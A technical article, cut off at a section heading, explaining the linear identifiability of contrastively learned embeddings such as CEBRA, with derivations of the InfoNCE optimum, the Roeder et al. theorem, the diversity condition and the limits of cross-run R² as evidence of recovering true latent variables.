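# Linear identifiability of contrastively learned embeddings, and what cross-run R² shows

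## Background: embeddings, contrastive training and identifiability

Dimensionality reduction replaces each data point, such as the activity of a hundred neurons at one moment, with a short list of numbers, called its embedding, that researchers can plot. They then look at the shape the embeddings form. For example, when a rat runs back and forth along a track, embeddings of activity in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory for places, can form a loop on which each point corresponds to a position and a direction of travel.

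The more flexible algorithms train a neural network to do the reduction. Training starts from random weights, so the embedding changes with the random seed. The loop may be rotated, flipped or stretched into an oval, which seems harmless, or it may become a figure of eight, which does not. A researcher with two embeddings of the same recording therefore has to decide whether they show the same finding. For certain training objectives, identifiability theory proves which differences can occur between two perfectly trained networks. The consistency score measures how well the best linear map carries one embedding onto the other.

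### Latent variables, encoders and runs

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that, by assumption, generated the data. The mixing function is the unknown function that turned the latent variables into the data. Both are easiest to see in synthetic data, where the experimenter builds them. In *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*, Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2023) drew points in a plane and passed them through a fixed, randomly initialised nonlinear network to get firing rates for 100 artificial neurons. They then added noise to get spike counts. The two coordinates in the plane are the latent variables, the fixed network is the mixing function, and the spike counts are the data.

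An encoder is a second network that takes only the spike counts as input, not the coordinates in the plane. Its output for a data point is that point's embedding. Ideally, the encoder undoes the mixing, and the embeddings together resemble the original plane. With a real recording, we have only the data and the encoder. The latent variables and the mixing function are part of a hypothesis about how the data were generated.

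The data can also be activations from an artificial neural network, called the base network. Each data point consists of the network's activations at one time step, and the network's weights stay fixed while the encoder trains. A run means training the encoder once from one random seed. Ten runs on one base network therefore use the same activations and differ only in the encoder's starting weights and the random choice of training samples.

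### Contrastive training

Ordinary supervised training needs a target for every data point, which nobody has for unobserved variables, but contrastive training needs only comparisons. At each step, the researcher's sampling rule supplies one positive sample, which should end up near a reference point in the embedding, and a number of negative samples, which should end up further away. In a common version, which *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) describes, the positive is an altered copy of the reference. In a time series, it can be the data point a moment later.

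The loss that turns these comparisons into a training signal is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. In the form that Schneider and colleagues use, with one encoder $f$ for all samples, it reads

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\psi(x, y^{+}) + \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\psi(x, y_i)}\right], \qquad \psi(x, y) = \frac{f(x)^{\top} f(y)}{\tau}.$$

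Here $x$ is the reference, $y^{+}$ is the positive, $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the negatives, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws of all of them. The function $\psi$ scores the similarity of two embeddings as their dot product divided by the temperature $\tau$, a positive number that sets how strongly small differences in similarity count. The loss is lower when the positive scores higher and the negatives score lower.

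Suppose there are two negatives and the temperature is 1. An encoder that has learned nothing and gives every pair a similarity of 0 has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If training moves the positive's similarity to 0.9 and the negatives' to 0.1 and −0.4, the loss falls to about −0.33. In van den Oord and colleagues' original version, the sum also includes the positive, so the loss is the cross-entropy of a classifier that has to pick the positive from the three samples. With the same similarities, that classifier would give the positive a probability of 58%, compared with 33% for guessing at random. The extra term in the sum matters less as the number of negatives grows.

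The formula does not refer to latent variables, so the encoder can learn about them only through the data and the sampling rule that the researcher chooses.

### CEBRA

CEBRA, the method of Schneider and colleagues, makes that choice explicit. The name stands for "Consistent EmBeddings of high-dimensional Recordings using Auxiliary variables", according to its page on PyPI, the Python package index. In the discovery-driven mode, the auxiliary variable is time alone: the reference is a randomly drawn moment, the positive is the data point a fixed interval later, and the negatives are other random moments. In the hypothesis-driven mode, it is a label such as the rat's position. Schneider and colleagues explain how this mode selects positives in the supplementary notes to *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*. The algorithm first collects all the changes in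 position over the fixed interval. It then draws one at random and adds it to the reference's position. The positive is the data point whose position is closest to the result, among those where the rat was running in the same direction. Two data points from opposite ends of the session can therefore form a positive pair. A hybrid mode combines time and labels.

For most of their experiments, Schneider and colleagues used a small encoder, a convolutional network with five layers that takes ten consecutive time bins as input. Its last step scales the output to length one, so an embedding of three numbers is a point on the surface of a sphere, and the dot product of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. A variant of the method does not fix the length and measures similarity by negative squared distance. Schneider and colleagues found that CEBRA gave more consistent embeddings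 across repeated runs than the other algorithms they tested, and they recommend requiring consistency before taking any such embedding seriously. *Dyadic Neural Dynamics* (2025), a study in social neuroscience, also lists consistency between runs with different seeds among its four main measures of a trained model, along with decoding accuracy and the final loss.

Schneider and colleagues built CEBRA for brain recordings, and that is still its main use. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark for recordings from many brain regions, includes it as a baseline and treats the choice between time, behaviour and hybrid sampling as a setting to tune separately for every task and session. But CEBRA does not require biological data. Its input is a table with one row per time step and one column per signal. The default settings can handle hundreds or thousands of columns, and many layers in artificial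 networks are also that size. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) applied CEBRA to recurrent networks. Their base networks, the main one with 512 units, had learned to find a reward on a virtual track by keeping count of their own movement. They fitted a separate CEBRA model to the activity at each phase of training, as a nonlinear check on the low-dimensional structure they had found with principal component analysis. The fact that CEBRA can be run on activations is not evidence that activations satisfy the assumptions of the theorems.

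### Identifiability up to a class of maps

Two training runs almost never produce numerically identical embeddings, so embeddings count as the same if they match after a permitted transformation. A model is identifiable up to a class of maps if any two optimal solutions differ only by a map from that class, and this is a stronger claim when the class is smaller.

Imagine the embedding as a drawing on a rubber sheet with the origin pinned down. A linear map, which is multiplication by a matrix, can rotate the sheet, flip it, stretch it or shear it. A circle may become an ellipse, but straight lines stay straight and parallel lines stay parallel. An affine map does the same and then slides the whole sheet, so the origin moves too. A rigid map treats the drawing as if it were on glass: it can turn it, flip it and slide it, and every distance between two points survives. None of these can bend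 a straight line into a curve. (The maps in identifiability theorems are usually invertible as well, since otherwise a matrix could flatten the drawing onto a line.)

The class of transformations relating the runs determines what a researcher can infer from a plot of the embedding. If runs agree only up to a linear map, the first coordinate has no meaning of its own, because another run may spread the same information over all three coordinates. Angles and relative distances are equally unreliable, but anything a linear readout can extract is preserved. Schneider and colleagues point out in the supplementary notes that a linear regression from the embedding to behaviour would perform equally well on every such run, and linear readouts are common in neuroscience.

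### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

Whether different runs learn equivalent embeddings is a separate question from whether any of them has found the latent variables. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) defines the two properties separately. Let $f_\theta$ be the encoder with weights $\theta$, let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of all weights that minimise the expected loss, and let $\mathcal{H}$ be the permitted class of maps.

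Statistical identifiability holds if, for every two solutions $\theta$ and $\theta'$ in $\mathcal{S}$, some map $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ gives

$$\lVert f_\theta - h \circ f_{\theta'} \rVert \le \epsilon .$$

Structural identifiability brings in $u$, the function that returns the true latent variables behind each data point. It holds if, for every solution $\theta$ in $\mathcal{S}$, some $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ gives

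$$\lVert h \circ f_\theta - u \rVert \le \epsilon .$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ is zero in the exact case, and the double bars denote the largest discrepancy over the data, not the average. Nelson and colleagues summarise the two definitions as representations that are consistent and representations that are consistently "correct". Both definitions describe perfect minimisers of the loss over the whole data distribution, which no actual training run produces.

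In the exact case, structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If $h_1$ maps one run onto $u$ and $h_2$ maps another run onto $u$, then $h_2$ followed by the inverse of $h_1$ maps the second run onto the first. The converse is false, since two runs can match each other without either matching $u$.

Nelson and colleagues trace the statistical notion to textbook statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if different values of it give different distributions. The structural notion comes from econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether only one structure within a model could have produced the observed distribution. Asking this assumes that the model contains the true structure. Most results in linear independent component analysis, a classical technique for unmixing signals and a forerunner of CEBRA, need that assumption anyway, so the two properties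 tend to occur together. Nelson and colleagues suspect that this is why later authors used one word for both.

An example where they come apart needs a way to measure agreement. The standard one is $R^2$, the share of the variance in a target that a prediction accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the target's value at data point $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the target's mean. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0. Worse predictions go negative: when Schneider and colleagues shuffled the labels before training and then decoded the rat's position from the embedding, they got an $R^2$ of about −0.5. For the consistency score the target is one run's embedding, and the prediction is a linear function of another run's embedding.

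Nelson and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to data from a curve. With enough data, every least-squares fit gives the same line, but that line does not match the curve. The same can happen with latent variables. Suppose that the only latent variable is a rat's position $p$, spread evenly from 0 at one end of a track to 1 at the other, and that every optimal run returns $p^2$ times some constant. Any run then predicts any other perfectly, with a cross-run $R^2$ of exactly 1, yet no affine map turns $p^2$ into $p$. The best affine map reaches an $R^2$ of 15/16, or about 0.94, but on a 1.6-metre track it misplaces a rat at the starting end by 30 centimetres. Because $R^2$ averages over data points, it can hide an error that would show up in the largest discrepancy, which is the quantity Nelson and colleagues use in their definitions.

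Embeddings from different runs can also match when they all omit a latent variable. CEBRA lets the researcher sample positives and negatives evenly across a factor, such as animal identity, so that the embedding does not encode it. If that factor did help to generate the data, every run will omit it, and the omission will not lower the consistency score. More generally, as Schneider and colleagues note, the pairs in hypothesis-driven training need not reflect how the data arose.

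Schneider and colleagues sampled the true coordinates in their synthetic experiment with 100 artificial neurons, so they could regress those coordinates on the embedding. They did not have true coordinates for the rat hippocampus data, so they could compare those embeddings only with one another and with measured behaviour.

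## What a contrastive loss learns at its optimum

Proving that two optimal runs agree requires knowing what an optimal run looks like. With unlimited data, the InfoNCE loss is lowest when the similarity of a reference and a sample equals their log density ratio, plus a term that may depend on the reference but not on the sample. The log density ratio is the logarithm of the sample's probability density as a positive for that reference divided by its density as a negative.

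### Deriving the optimum

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the density of positive samples for a reference $x$, and $q(y \mid x)$ the density of negative samples. The loss rises with the number of negatives $n$ simply because the sum has more terms. Schneider and colleagues therefore subtract $\log n$ and let $n$ grow without limit, which turns the sum into an average over $q$:

$$\mathcal{L}[\psi] = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\, e^{\psi(x,y)} - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\, \psi(x,y)\Big].$$

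For the moment $\psi$ can be any function of two data points, whether or not an encoder could produce it.

Now fix one reference $x$ and write $Z(x)$ for the average $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\, e^{\psi(x,y)}$. The scores imply a guess about where the positives lie, namely the distribution

$$\hat{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\, e^{\psi(x,y)}}{Z(x)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far this guess is from the truth. It is $D(p \,\|\, \hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p} \log (p/\hat p)$, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Substituting the formula for $\hat p$ gives

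$$D(p \,\|\, \hat p) = D(p \,\|\, q) + \log Z(x) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\, \psi(x,y).$$

The last two terms are exactly the loss at $x$, so the loss at $x$ equals $D(p \,\|\, \hat p) - D(p \,\|\, q)$. Training cannot change $D(p \,\|\, q)$, which depends only on the sampling rule. The best it can do is bring $D(p \,\|\, \hat p)$ down to zero, and that happens when $e^{\psi} = Z(x)\, p/q$. Taking logarithms,

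$$\psi^*(x,y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + C(x), \qquad \mathcal{L}[\psi^*] = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\, D\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $C$ can be any function of the reference. If positives and negatives had the same distribution, the log ratio would be zero everywhere and there would be nothing to learn.

Schneider and colleagues derive the same result with calculus. They change $\psi$ slightly in the direction of a function $h(x,y)$ and find where the loss stops changing. The second derivative is the variance of $h$ under $\hat p$, which is never negative and is zero only if $h$ is the same for every sample $y$. The loss is therefore convex in $\psi$, and its only flat directions are changes to $C(x)$. It need not be convex in the network weights, so the result does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the minimum. *Statistical Consistency and Generalization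 of Contrastive Representation Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also proves that a score minimises the loss if and only if it has this form.

The mixing function drops out of the ratio because changing variables from data to latent variables multiplies $p$ and $q$ by the same factor. This holds if the mixing function is smooth and never maps two latent values to the same data point. The target of training therefore depends on how the latent variables of references, positives and negatives relate, not on whether the data are spike counts or activations.

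### An example with three outcomes

Suppose there is one reference and a sample can take only three values. Negatives are uniform over these values, and positives take them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Sample | $q$ | $p$ | $p/q$ | Log ratio | Log ratio plus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.74 | 5.74 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.51 | 4.49 |
| C | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −1.20 | 3.80 |

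If the scores equal the log ratios, the average of $e^\psi$ over the negatives is 1, and its logarithm is 0. The average score of a positive is $0.7 \times 0.74 - 0.2 \times 0.51 - 0.1 \times 1.20 \approx 0.30$, so the loss is about −0.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If every score is zero, the loss is 0. A cruder set of scores, 1 for A and 0 for the others, gives −0.25. Those scores imply probabilities of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, and the loss is 0.05 higher than at the optimum because that is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the implied ones.

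Adding 5 to every optimal score raises the positive's average score from 0.30 to 5.30 and the logarithm from 0 to 5, so the loss stays at −0.30.

### Why the offset is free

InfoNCE only compares samples for the same reference, so adding the same amount to all their scores has no effect. The older noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) loss trains a classifier to label each sample separately as positive or negative. With equal numbers of both, the correct probability that sample C is a positive is $0.1/(0.1 + 0.333)$, or 23%. The classifier computes this probability as $1/(1+e^{-\psi})$, which gives 23% for a score of −1.20, but adding 5 to the score raises it to 98%. NCE therefore penalises the shift, and its optimum has $C(x) = 0$.

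Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, worked out the consequences for language modelling, where the reference is the preceding text and the sample is the next word. Turning scores into probabilities requires a separate normalising constant for each possible preceding text, and the number of these texts grows exponentially with their length. NCE finds the right probabilities only if the scoring function can represent all these constants. InfoNCE-type losses do not have this requirement, because the constants are absorbed into $C(x)$.

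This freedom is a problem when comparing scores across references. *Arrive and Survive* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, removes the offset after training by subtracting the logarithm of the average $e^\psi$ over negatives. In the example above, that logarithm is 5, and subtracting it restores the log ratios. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the loss by giving the classifier an extra class for the case where none of the samples is the positive. This determines the offset, and with a single sample the new loss reduces to NCE. The change gave much better estimates of density ratios, but the embeddings performed no better on other tasks.

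### How many coordinates the optimum needs

So far $\psi$ could be any function, but an encoder has to produce it as a dot product of two embeddings. The optimal scores form a table with a row for every reference and a column for every sample. Embeddings with $d$ coordinates can produce this table only if its rank is at most $d$, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same $d$ rows.

Suppose an animal is on a circular track, with the reference at angle $u$ and the negatives uniform around the track, and the log density of a positive at angle $v$ is $\kappa \cos(v-u)$ plus a constant. Since $\cos(v-u) = \cos u \cos v + \sin u \sin v$, the two-dimensional embedding $(\cos u, \sin u)$ with temperature $1/\kappa$ reaches the optimum exactly. If positives are also fairly common on the opposite side of the track, the log density may have a further term proportional to $\cos 2(v-u)$. That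 term needs two more coordinates, so a three-dimensional embedding cannot reach the optimum, however large the network is.

*Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) treats the general case with separate encoders for references and samples. It writes the log density ratio as a weighted sum of terms, each a function of the reference times a function of the sample. A $d$-dimensional embedding can represent $d$ terms. If only finitely many weights are nonzero, that many coordinates are enough. Otherwise, under some regularity conditions, the best achievable loss exceeds the true minimum by at most a constant times the sum of the squared weights left out. If the squared weights fall off as $1/i^3$, going from three coordinates to seven cuts this bound to a quarter. Keeping the largest terms is not necessarily optimal for InfoNCE, though, because the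 loss measures error by KL divergence, not squared distance.

Even with too few coordinates, the learned embedding need not be arbitrary. The spectral contrastive loss is a relative of InfoNCE that uses squares in place of exponentials. Its best $k$-dimensional encoder consists, up to a rotation, of the top $k$ singular vectors of a normalised table of pair probabilities, provided the $k$th and $(k+1)$th singular values differ. *Identifiable Contrastive Learning with Automatic Feature Importance Discovery* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2023) uses this formula, which is specific to the spectral loss.

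Using one encoder for both references and samples, as Schneider and colleagues do in their experiments, forces the score of $x$ with $y$ to equal the score of $y$ with $x$. If the positive is the next moment, an animal that always runs clockwise breaks this symmetry, because a point slightly ahead is a likely positive and a point slightly behind is not. Two encoders could represent this drift by rotating one embedding relative to the other, which a single encoder with a dot product cannot do.

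### Gaussian steps in flat space and on a sphere

Even a very simple process can be out of reach. Suppose the latent variables live in ordinary flat space, the negatives are uniform, and the positive is a Gaussian step away from the reference. With a convenient choice of units,

$$\log p(v \mid u) = -\lVert v - u\rVert^2 + \text{const} = 2u^\top v - \lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert v \rVert^2 + \text{const}.$$

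The term $2u^\top v$ is already a dot product, and $-\lVert u\rVert^2$ can go into $C(u)$, but $-\lVert v\rVert^2$ depends on the sample, so it has to stay in the score. Leaving it out can rank samples in the wrong order. For example, on a line with the reference at 1, a sample at 1 is much more likely to be a positive than a sample at 3, but $2uv$ gives them scores of 2 and 6. Subtracting $v^2$ changes the scores to 1 and −3, which have the correct order and difference.

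Schneider and colleagues supply the missing term with an extra coordinate, where the sample's encoder outputs $-\lVert v\rVert^2$ and the reference's encoder outputs a constant. This works only with two different encoders. With a shared encoder, symmetry would force $f(u)^\top f(v) = c - \lVert u - v\rVert^2$ for some constant $c$ (taking the temperature as 1). Setting $v = u$ shows that every embedding would have length $\sqrt{c}$, so they would all lie on a sphere. Distances between embeddings would also be $\sqrt{2}$ times the distances between the latent variables, so three points on a straight line would have embeddings on a straight line. But a straight line meets a sphere in at most two points, so no shared encoder can satisfy the equation, however many coordinates it outputs.

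This mismatch can be avoided in two cases. In the first, the loss uses the negative squared distance between embeddings instead of the dot product, which is an option in CEBRA. The latent variables themselves are then an optimal embedding. In the second, the latent variables lie on a sphere, so the $\lVert v\rVert^2$ term is the same for every sample. The positives then follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the sphere's counterpart of a Gaussian, with log density $\kappa u^\top v$ plus a constant. Embeddings of length one can match it exactly, but only at temperature $1/\kappa$. If the data are flat and the embedding is spherical, the mismatch may still be small, because a small patch of a sphere is nearly flat and a low temperature lets the encoder use a small patch.

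### Positives that must share a label

Discrete labels create a different obstacle. In CEBRA's hypothesis-driven mode, a positive must have the same label as the reference, while negatives can come from the whole dataset. A sample with a different label is never a positive, so its density ratio is 0 and the logarithm of that ratio is minus infinity. The dot product of finite embeddings is always finite, so no encoder reaches the optimum.

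Embeddings of length one can bring the loss very close to its minimum even when their scores cannot match the log density ratio. With two equally common labels and positives drawn uniformly within a label, the density ratio is 2 within a label and 0 across labels, and the lowest possible loss is $-\log 2 \approx -0.69$. The best arrangement of length-one embeddings puts the two groups at opposite points, which gives a loss of $-\log 2 + \log(1 + e^{-2/\tau})$. This is −0.57 at a temperature of 1 and within a few billionths of the minimum at 0.1. At the lower temperature, much lower scores across labels would barely change the loss, so a low loss does not determine those scores.

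*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) describes the same limit in document search, where a document is either relevant to a query or not. If two relevant documents have unequal scores for one query, multiplying all scores by an ever larger factor sends the loss to infinity. Scores across labels have to fall without limit while scores within a label stay equal.

CEBRA's sampling rule for the rat hippocampus data excludes positives from the other running direction or from much further along the track. Most pairs of moments therefore have a log ratio of minus infinity, so a theorem about exact minimisers does not strictly apply to the model trained on these data.

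The minimum loss is finite in all these cases. Li, Ying and colleagues show that this requires the log density ratio to have a finite mean absolute value over positive pairs, and that sufficiently large encoders can then get arbitrarily close to the minimum. The condition fails if the positive is a deterministic function of the reference, such as the next state of a noiseless system with continuous states. The KL divergence is then infinite and the loss has no lower bound.

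### Goodness of fit

The value of the loss gives some indication of how far training has progressed. The *Metrics* page of CEBRA's documentation defines goodness of fit as $\log n$ minus the InfoNCE loss and reports it in bits. An embedding that has collapsed to a single point scores 0. With unlimited negatives, the highest possible score is the average KL divergence between positives and negatives, which is 0.43 bits in the three-outcome example.

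A score is thus informative only when compared with its ceiling. Schneider and colleagues note that researchers can compute the ceiling numerically in the hypothesis-driven mode, because they choose both distributions. In the time-only mode, the ceiling depends on how the unobserved latent variables change over time, so researchers cannot compute it, and a score of 1.5 bits could be close to the ceiling or far below it.

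The ceiling also depends on the choice of labels, which complicates using the score to pick the best hypothesis, as Schneider and colleagues do. If positives must also share a binary label that is independent of everything else and has equally common values, the ceiling rises by exactly one bit. A model trained with the extra label can therefore score higher than one trained without it while being further from its own optimum.

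The maximum score also depends on the number of negatives. CEBRA's sum leaves out the positive, so with a finite number of negatives the score can exceed the KL divergence, which Schneider and colleagues give as its upper limit. In the three-outcome example, the optimal scores would give 0.69 bits with two negatives, compared with a KL divergence of 0.43 bits. With 512 negatives, the excess is below a thousandth of a bit. Including the positive in the sum, as the original InfoNCE does, instead keeps the score below the KL divergence. Ryu and colleagues calculate that with one positive and a KL divergence of 2 bits, the score cannot exceed 1.19 bits with three negatives or 1.93 bits with 63.

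## Why two optimal runs agree up to a linear map

Two runs at the optimum of InfoNCE may add different offsets $C(x)$ to their scores. The offset cancels when we subtract one sample's score from another's for the same reference, so these differences are the same in both runs. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two runs agree on all these differences and the samples vary enough, one run's embedding is an invertible matrix times the other's. Their proof is similar to earlier ones for nonlinear independent component analysis, but simpler.

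### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers models with two encoders, $f$ for references and $g$ for samples, each with $M$ outputs. Given a reference $x$ and a set $S$ of candidate samples, the model's probability that $y$ is the positive is

$$p(y \mid x, S) = \frac{e^{f(x)^\top g(y)}}{\sum_{y' \in S} e^{f(x)^\top g(y')}} .$$

Many models have this form. In an image classifier, the candidates are the class labels, and $g(y)$ is the last layer's weight vector for class $y$. In a language model, they are the possible next tokens. In CEBRA, they are data points, and $g$ is usually $f$ divided by the temperature.

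Suppose two runs, $(f, g)$ and $(f', g')$, give equal probabilities for every reference and every candidate set. Suppose also that $M$ pairs of samples $(a_i, b_i)$ can appear as candidates for every reference, and that in each run the $M$ difference vectors $g(a_i) - g(b_i)$ are linearly independent. Then there is one invertible matrix $A$ such that $f'(x) = A f(x)$ for every $x$.

The proof starts with one reference and one pair of samples $a$ and $b$. Equal probabilities mean equal likelihood ratios. The sum in the denominator is the same for both candidates, so it cancels:

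$$\frac{e^{f(x)^\top g(a)}}{e^{f(x)^\top g(b)}} = \frac{e^{f'(x)^\top g'(a)}}{e^{f'(x)^\top g'(b)}} .$$

Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences:

$$\big(g(a) - g(b)\big)^\top f(x) = \big(g'(a) - g'(b)\big)^\top f'(x) .$$

This is one linear equation for the $M$ unknown coordinates of $f'(x)$, so we need $M$ of them. Let $L$ be the matrix whose columns are run 1's difference vectors, and $L'$ the same for run 2. The $M$ equations together are

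$$L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x) .$$

The columns of $L'$ are linearly independent, so we can invert it:

$$f'(x) = A f(x), \qquad A = (L'^\top)^{-1} L^\top .$$

The matrix $A$ is invertible because both of its factors are. It depends only on the sample embeddings, so it is the same for every reference. (Roeder and colleagues drop a transpose when they name $A$ at the end of their proof, but the line before is correct.)

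This argument does not involve the latent variables or the mixing function. Suppose a researcher pairs data points using invented labels, and the encoder is flexible enough to fit the pairs exactly. If the samples vary enough, all optimal runs will still agree up to a linear map, on an embedding of the invented labels. Theorems about recovering the true latent variables need further assumptions. For example, *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) proves one such result for latent variables that lie in a convex region and a loss whose similarity measure suits them.

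### An example in two dimensions

Take three samples, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and compare the first two with $c$.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference vector for $a$ and $c$ | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Difference vector for $b$ and $c$ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Embedding of the reference | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Score differences | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |

In run 1, the reference has embedding (3, 1), so sample $a$ scores 3 more than $c$, and $b$ scores 1 more. If run 2 embeds the reference at $(s, t)$, it must satisfy $2s + t = 3$ and $t = 1$. The only solution is (1, 1). Both runs then give the three samples probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The matrix from run 1 to run 2 is

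$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & -1/2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and it works for other references too. It sends (1, 3) to (−1, 3), for example, and the score differences are 1 and 3 in both runs.

Lengths and angles do differ between the two runs. In run 1, the embeddings (3, 1) and (1, 3) have equal length and are 53° apart. In run 2, one is more than twice as long as the other, and they are 63° apart.

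### The diversity condition

Roeder and colleagues call the requirement of $M$ independent difference vectors the diversity condition. Without sample $b$, the example has only one difference vector, (2, 1), and run 2 has to satisfy only $2s + t = 3$. The solutions now include (0, 3) and (2, −1) as well as (1, 1), and every point of the form $(1, 1) + r\,(1, -2)$ gives the right score difference. The direction (1, −2) is free because it is perpendicular to (2, 1). The number $r$ can differ for each reference and vary as irregularly as the encoder allows, so no linear map from run 1 can predict it.

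With $K$ classes, subtracting one class's vector from each of the others gives $K - 1$ difference vectors, and all other differences are combinations of these. The condition therefore requires $K \ge M + 1$, but meeting this bound is not enough. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample with three tokens in two dimensions, whose vectors are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Three tokens meet the bound, but these vectors lie on one line, so all their differences point along the second axis. A second model can add a cosine wave to the first coordinate of every reference embedding without changing any probability. For a three-dimensional embedding, the condition requires at least four samples whose embeddings do not all lie in one plane.

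Roeder and colleagues consider this a mild assumption for neural networks, since randomly initialised weights almost never produce exactly dependent vectors. However, the theorem is about networks at the optimum, and reaching the optimum can require dependent vectors. The score differences form a table. If the encoders have more outputs than the table's rank, at least one encoder must leave a direction unused, because otherwise the rank would be too high. If the samples' encoder does so, the reference embeddings can vary freely in that direction.

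Even without the condition, two runs can partly agree. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models with the same output probabilities match up to an invertible linear map once we project their embeddings onto the directions that affect the scores. In the example without sample $b$, run 2's embedding determines run 1's first coordinate, which is always $2s + t$. Both models have the same number of directions that affect the scores, even if their embeddings have different numbers of coordinates.

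### One matrix for every reference

Roeder and colleagues' version of the condition requires that $M$ suitable pairs of samples exist for any given reference. Read literally, this allows the pairs to differ between references, in which case the proof gives a matrix $A(x)$ that may change with $x$.

Suppose a researcher pools recordings from two sessions but draws each reference's positives and negatives only from its own session. The loss then never compares data points across sessions. Rotating session 2's embedding by 90° while leaving session 1's fixed therefore doesn't change the loss. If each session satisfies the diversity condition on its own, a linear map fitted within either session would match two optimal runs perfectly, but there may be no single linear map that matches them on the pooled data.

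*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by using one fixed set of labels for all inputs. In CEBRA, drawing negatives from the whole dataset for every reference has the same effect. In that paper's result, diversity in one run is also enough, provided that the reference embeddings span all $M$ dimensions too. The table of score differences then has rank $M$, so the other run cannot reproduce it with fewer than $M$ directions.

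### Applying the theorem to CEBRA

Schneider and colleagues apply the theorem to CEBRA in Proposition 3 of their supplementary notes. If two models use the dot product, minimise the loss and satisfy the diversity condition, their embeddings agree up to a linear map. They point out that researchers can check the diversity condition on a trained model and its dataset.

Their proof needs two small repairs. First, Roeder and colleagues' formula is a probability only if the candidate set includes the positive, and CEBRA's sum leaves it out. The loss of −0.33 in the earlier example with two negatives would give a "probability" of about 1.4. Second, the proof infers equal probabilities from equal loss values, but different guesses can have the same loss. In the example with three outcomes, an overconfident guess of 0.83, 0.11 and 0.06 has about the same loss as an underconfident guess of 0.58, 0.21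 and 0.21. We can avoid both problems by starting from the unique form of the optimal scores. Two runs that reach it have equal score differences, and the rest of the proof then holds.

This repair works only if the encoders can reach the optimal scores. When they cannot, even the best achievable runs may differ by more than a linear map. With the spectral contrastive loss, for example, the embedding can have only one dimension left for two latent variables that influence the pairs equally strongly. One run may then encode the first variable and another run the second. The two runs have equal loss, but no linear map turns one embedding into the other.

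### The rank condition and Proposition 2

The diversity condition is about trained encoders, so it cannot be checked before training. Schneider and colleagues replace it with a condition on the sampling distributions. Let $u$ be the $d$ latent variables of the reference and $v$ those of the sample. The condition is that the $d \times d$ matrix with entries

$$\frac{\partial^2}{\partial u_i\, \partial v_j} \log \frac{p(v \mid u)}{q(v \mid u)}$$

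has rank $d$. Each entry measures how a change in one of the reference's latent variables affects the benefit of changing one of the sample's. If the negatives are uniform and the log density of the positives is $-\lVert v - u \rVert^2$ plus a constant, the matrix is twice the identity, so the condition holds. If positives and negatives have the same distribution for one latent variable, regardless of the reference, that variable contributes nothing and the rank drops by one.

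Proposition 2 uses this condition to show that the encoder keeps all the latent variables apart. Let $h(u)$ be the embedding of a reference with latent variables $u$, and $k(v)$ the embedding of a sample with latent variables $v$. At the optimum, $h(u)^\top k(v)/\tau$ equals the log density ratio plus $C(u)$. Differentiating with respect to both $u$ and $v$ removes $C(u)$ and leaves

$$\frac{1}{\tau} J_h(u)^\top J_k(v) = \text{the matrix of rank } d ,$$

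where the Jacobians $J_h$ and $J_k$ contain the derivatives of $h$ and $k$. A product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors, so both Jacobians have rank $d$. Any small change in the latent variables therefore moves the embedding.

Schneider and colleagues conclude from this that $h$ and $k$ are bijective, meaning that different latent values have different embeddings. This does not follow from the ranks alone. The map $(s, t) \mapsto (e^s \cos t, e^s \sin t)$ has a Jacobian of full rank everywhere, yet it sends $(s, t)$ and $(s, t + 2\pi)$ to the same point. The conclusion still holds for $h$ if the negatives do not depend on the reference. Two references with the same embedding give every sample the same score, so at the optimum they must have the same distribution of positives. Gaussian steps from two different starting points have different distributions, so the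 starting points must have different embeddings.

### Proposition 4 and the missing constant

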